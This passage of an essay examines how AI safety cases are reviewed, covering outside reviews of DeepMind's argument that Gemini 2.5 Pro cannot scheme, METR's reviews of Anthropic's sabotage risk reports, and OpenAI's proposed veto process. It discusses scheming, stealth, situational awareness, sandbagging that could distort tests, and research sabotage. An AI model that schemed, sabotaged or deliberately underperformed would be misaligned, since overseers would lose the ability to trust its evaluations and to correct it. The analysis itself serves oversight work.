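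Such connections can be easy to see after an accident. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed that a good proof should be "convertible", meaning that anyone who found a counterexample to the theorem could trace it to the step that failed. A crash is a kind of counterexample to a safety case. Most of the Nimrod's wreckage disappeared, but the inquiry could trace the accident to H73. The FAA could likewise identify the single sensor and the repeated commands. Both arguments were fairly convertible, but that did not protect the people on board.

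Surveyability and convertibility both concern what readers could do with an argument. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell acknowledge that whether a community has actually surveyed a proof is a separate, factual question. The people who signed off the Nimrod reports had access to them, and a group of competent engineers could have surveyed the reports in full. A decision-maker therefore needs to know who read each part, how far they got and what they left unresolved.

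## Reviews of published safety cases for frontier AI

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six outside reviewers later each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total, for a single round of comments (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). DeepMind explained what it meant by the top-level claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

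### The argument that Gemini could not scheme

The top-level claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI system would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in.
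2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks either that level of stealth or sufficient situational awareness.

The conclusion follows if both branches are true. DeepMind supported the first with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests on tasks meant to stand in for real scheming.

The second branch is fairly robust because it claims only that Gemini lacks stealth or situational awareness, so it fails only if the tests are wrong about both. But a model that deliberately underperformed could distort both sets of results, and the reviewers point out that DeepMind gave no proof that Gemini had not done so. The second branch also doesn't establish safety if the first is false, because a model might then cause severe harm while lacking one of the two abilities.

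The reviewers found the first branch weak. It assumes that people working under a company's normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the best of them to cause it. Barrett and colleagues give two counterexamples, in each of which one bad change got past the ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a trading firm, installed code incorrectly, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

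The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, and that someone who meant to do damage would have to make the change look innocent. That would take some stealth, but the premise is that it would take the stealth of the most skilled humans, and CrowdStrike's update suggests that much less might be enough. DeepMind had labelled its evidence for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph saying that oversight of employees had historically been good enough to stop all but the most skilled.

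The reviewers had to look outside the safety case to find the CrowdStrike counterexample, and they needed some knowledge of how large computer systems fail to do so.

### Terms the reviewers had to define themselves

DeepMind's safety case does not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide what qualifies. The reviewers said they could not review a safety claim until someone specified what it meant, so they chose their own threshold, which also included 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

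The reviewers had similar trouble working out what the safety case covered. "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few DeepMind researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search, Android and Chrome. It was unclear whether the case covered a person misusing a model that was also scheming. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research.

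Much of the reviewers' work came from these gaps. They drew up their own model of the system, list of ways it could cause harm and estimate of how strict the case needed to be. Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked DeepMind for the missing material before continuing.

### Who read what

All six reviewers first read the whole case alone and noted their concerns, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. Two of them then checked the logic of every element, each taking one branch before they swapped and criticised each other's work. They recorded their doubts as defeaters on a diagram of the argument.

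Swapping takes more work than dividing the task once, but afterwards two people have thought about both branches and the step that joins them. The three specialists who checked the case for the model M never swapped. Swapping would be harder with a longer argument, which has many more pairs of parts to cover.

Two members of the team also weighed the evidence by asking how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's particular tests of stealth, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked dangerous stealth in real use. The results for situational awareness were the same. They found that the exercise helped them look at the evidence from different angles, but they did not find its output directly useful, and they recommend it only if there is time.

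Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases against central parts of DeepMind's argument. In the first, they challenged the use of tests to show that an ability is absent. In the second, they challenged the comparison with human employees, because AI systems work faster and produce more than people can realistically check. In the third, they objected that DeepMind gave evidence about the product but none about the process or organisation behind it, which would not be enough for an aircraft or a medical device.

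The review shows that outsiders can find serious problems in a published safety case. It doesn't show that the reviewers found them because they used Assurance 2.0, since no second team reviewed the same case without that method, and Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, helped create it. Some of the reviewers had never worked on a safety case before, so the figure of four person-months is not a reliable estimate of the work an experienced team would need. Barrett and colleagues also praise DeepMind's case as unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters, and a vaguer case might have drawn fewer specific objections.

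### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had much better access to the developer. The table shows its first three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The times run from the day Anthropic shared the material to the last date METR gives for its own work. METR describes its teams only as small and does not say how many hours they worked.

| Review | What METR checked | Time | METR's conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
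| October 2025 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 10 weeks | Agreed that the risk was low |
| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 weeks | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Five-page section on automated research | 7 weeks | Agreed that the risk was very low, but not on the evidence in the report |

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw an unredacted copy of the report, a critique by another team inside Anthropic and sample data from tests. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions they expected their verdict to depend on. One assumption was that Anthropic had told METR everything that researchers would consider essential to judging the model's most dangerous abilities.

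The checklist uncovered a mistake. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. METR could not have found this by reading the report, because its writers did not know it either.

METR also wanted to ask employees the same questions without showing them Anthropic's answers. It had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into the models. So even with access to confidential material, METR still relied heavily on what Anthropic told it.

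METR's draft review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and its final review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues, though METR also added some new ones. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's team wrote that it largely agreed with the reviews. It also wrote that more time and discussion could have settled some of the remaining disagreements, but it chose to publish without waiting for that.

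For its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR asked more than two dozen questions. Some answers removed an objection, but one raised a new concern. Anthropic said that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made the result less alarming, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

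METR also noticed that a claim was missing. The report argues that Claude is unlikely to sabotage research at other AI companies. METR thought this argument would be much weaker if another major developer used Claude on a large scale with worse safeguards, and that the report should therefore have listed the assumption that none did. The 2025 report had listed it. Someone who checked only the new report, even line by line, could easily have missed the omission.

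In both 2026 reviews, METR relied partly on what had happened since the model's release. By March the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR would have been less confident without that record. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion in the section on automated research if it had had only the original report. Someone deciding whether to release the model would not have had this evidence.

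### Sixteen answers to a survey

A staff survey in the February report shows how much a reviewer can learn by looking beyond the text. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4.6 could not do its researchers' work. The model already scored near the top of most relevant tests, so the argument rested mainly on the survey, which covered 16 staff. According to the report, none of them believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to its tools.

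A reader who also opened the system card would have learned that five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Three had said it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that the follow-up could have pressured them to change their answers.

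METR then asked for more information, and Anthropic shared the survey questions. The most sceptical answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked the same if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to help rule a risk level in or out, and the main table had a label about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which meant it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the public report.

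The five pages take eight minutes to read, but a reader needs a second document to find the five changed answers. Learning about the missing answer required access to the company and someone who thought to ask. Even if METR spent only 20 hours on this review, reading the section once would have taken less than 1% of that time.

METR reviewed both the original and corrected versions of the two 2026 reports, and it recommends reading its reviews of the originals. This is sensible, because readers can't tell from a corrected report how many mistakes the original contained.

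### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside review of a risk report. The Next Web pointed out that the trust had not done so when the 186-page August report came out. METR has since published reviews of two of the report's three main subjects.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR published the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November, drawing on extensive private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning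 threshold. Neither review covers chemical or biological weapons.

The November review covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, just over 16 weeks earlier. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 in the meantime. A careful review can therefore arrive too late to inform one decision, though it may still help with the next.

Some people have also tried to read the whole report on their own. Zvi Mowshowitz found it "a rough one to fully get through". His *Anthropic Risk Report* works through all eight main claims about misalignment and says that many of the later supporting claims are hard for an outsider to evaluate. But he noticed how the parts depend on one another. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and about forty pages later the report acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail without it. A reviewer assigned only the fifth claim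 would need to know that. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, by another reader, explains the section on misalignment but not the other two subjects.

### Work that a shorter document would not save

These reviews took so long for several reasons, and cutting pages would deal with only some of them.

| Cause of the work | Example | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Comparing a survey result with the system card, or one claim with another forty pages later | Fewer pages, or related claims placed side by side |
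| Missing definitions | Choosing a threshold for "severe harm" | A sentence from the developer |
| Missing models | Working out what tools Gemini had and who at Google would use it | A description of the system and its users |
| Missing evidence | Asking how staff had answered a survey | The records, or access to people who have them |

Nobody has measured how much review time each of these causes accounts for. The DeepMind reviewers spent much of their effort supplying what the case lacked, and METR took seven weeks to review a five-page section, though some of that time must have been spent waiting for replies. Adding definitions, models and records would make a case longer but would probably still save reviewers time, because a company can quickly write down facts, such as which of its staff will use a model, that outsiders might debate for a week and still get wrong.

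A private answer resolves an objection only for the reviewer who receives it. When METR drops an objection because of something Anthropic told it in confidence, the next reader finds the same gap in the public report and has to raise the objection again or trust METR. A reader who trusts METR relies on its judgement as well as Anthropic's honesty.

### OpenAI's dissenting report and vetoes

OpenAI wants people to check the argument before a model is finished. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

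*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how safety cases are reviewed under OpenAI's guidelines for AI training. Once the case is ready, another team member writes a dissenting report on its possible flaws, with an independent estimate of the risk. The team running the training must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors must have enough access to verify the case. OpenAI was putting the guidelines into practice internally when it published them.

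To estimate each person's workload, suppose the safety case is 104 pages long, the length of Anthropic's February risk report, and the dissenting report and the response are ten pages each.

| Person | What they would have to read | Time to read it once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writer of the dissenting report | The case, and the records behind any claim they doubt | About 3 hours, plus the records |
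| Senior leader with a veto | The case, the dissenting report and the response | About 3½ hours |
| Auditor | All three, and enough records to test the main claims | About 3½ hours, plus the records |

The dissenter has by far the hardest job. This one colleague would have to do much of the work that took about four person-months for Gemini, though with better access and without having to guess what the system is. A colleague is also likely to share some of the team's assumptions and may not want to delay its work.

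Three leaders who each read the whole case might notice different faults. Each could save three hours by reading only the dissenting report and the response, but they would then mostly find the faults the dissenter had found, and giving all three a veto would be little better than giving one to a single leader.

The individual veto is still a good idea because a leader who has found a fatal flaw doesn't have to persuade the others. But the right to stop the run doesn't oblige a leader to read the case, and the advisers on the Nimrod safety case also had the power to object. OpenAI could ask each leader to record which parts they had read and which claim they thought weakest. Barrett and colleagues suggest something similar for outside reviewers, who would ideally pick out the weakest parts before seeing which ones the developer had chosen.

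### Auditors who stay

A reviewer who starts afresh with every report has to learn the company's terms, systems and earlier arguments. Standing auditors would learn these once and then follow the changes. They could notice that a claim had been dropped since the previous report, and might hear about 133 million unfiltered conversations before writing their review.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier AI company should give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

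Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-level access in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the team's six members have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic gave up its right to veto what they publish about risk. It had held that right over the March, May and October 2026 reviews, but METR published all three.

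Auditors with this much access don't have to start from the developer's argument. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed the risks itself in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An independent assessment can help find faults that the developer's framing hides, such as a hazard missing from its list. But it is also another long argument that the decision-maker has to read or trust.

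Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no power that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

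The point about power seems right, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. It is harder to judge from METR's work whether it is too close to Anthropic. METR has said publicly that one of Anthropic's arguments did not support its conclusion and that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold. But it agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in all four of the reviews whose conclusions appear here. That agreement could mean that the risk really was low, or that METR was too close to Anthropic to say otherwise.

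### Whether high-assurance cases will come

Aircraft makers have to justify very high confidence that their systems are safe, and some people doubt that AI developers will ever produce safety cases of that standard. The evidence is one obstacle. Barrett and colleagues argue that behavioural tests alone cannot support a high-stakes decision when nobody understands how the model works inside. OpenAI accepts that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

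Barrett and colleagues expect companies under intense commercial pressure to want quick reviews. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a risk threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He thinks companies should honour their thresholds even then, because they will always be tempted to rationalise when they are in a hurry to release. In the August report, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the old one covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts.

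Anthropic corrected its reports after METR's criticism. Mowshowitz, who had doubted that the reports would be worth much, now says he was wrong because they reveal a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose. But a developer can be candid without having a strong safety argument, and the arguments so far have depended heavily on what the models could not do.

In October 2025 Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR had objections but accepted the conclusion, partly because the model's abilities were limited. By February 2026 the tests no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones, and Anthropic was relying on the opinions of 16 of its staff. By November METR thought that the early warning threshold might already have been crossed. DeepMind's case has the same weakness. It relies on the claim that Gemini lacks certain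 abilities, but Barrett and colleagues note that developers are working to add some of these because they make a model more useful.
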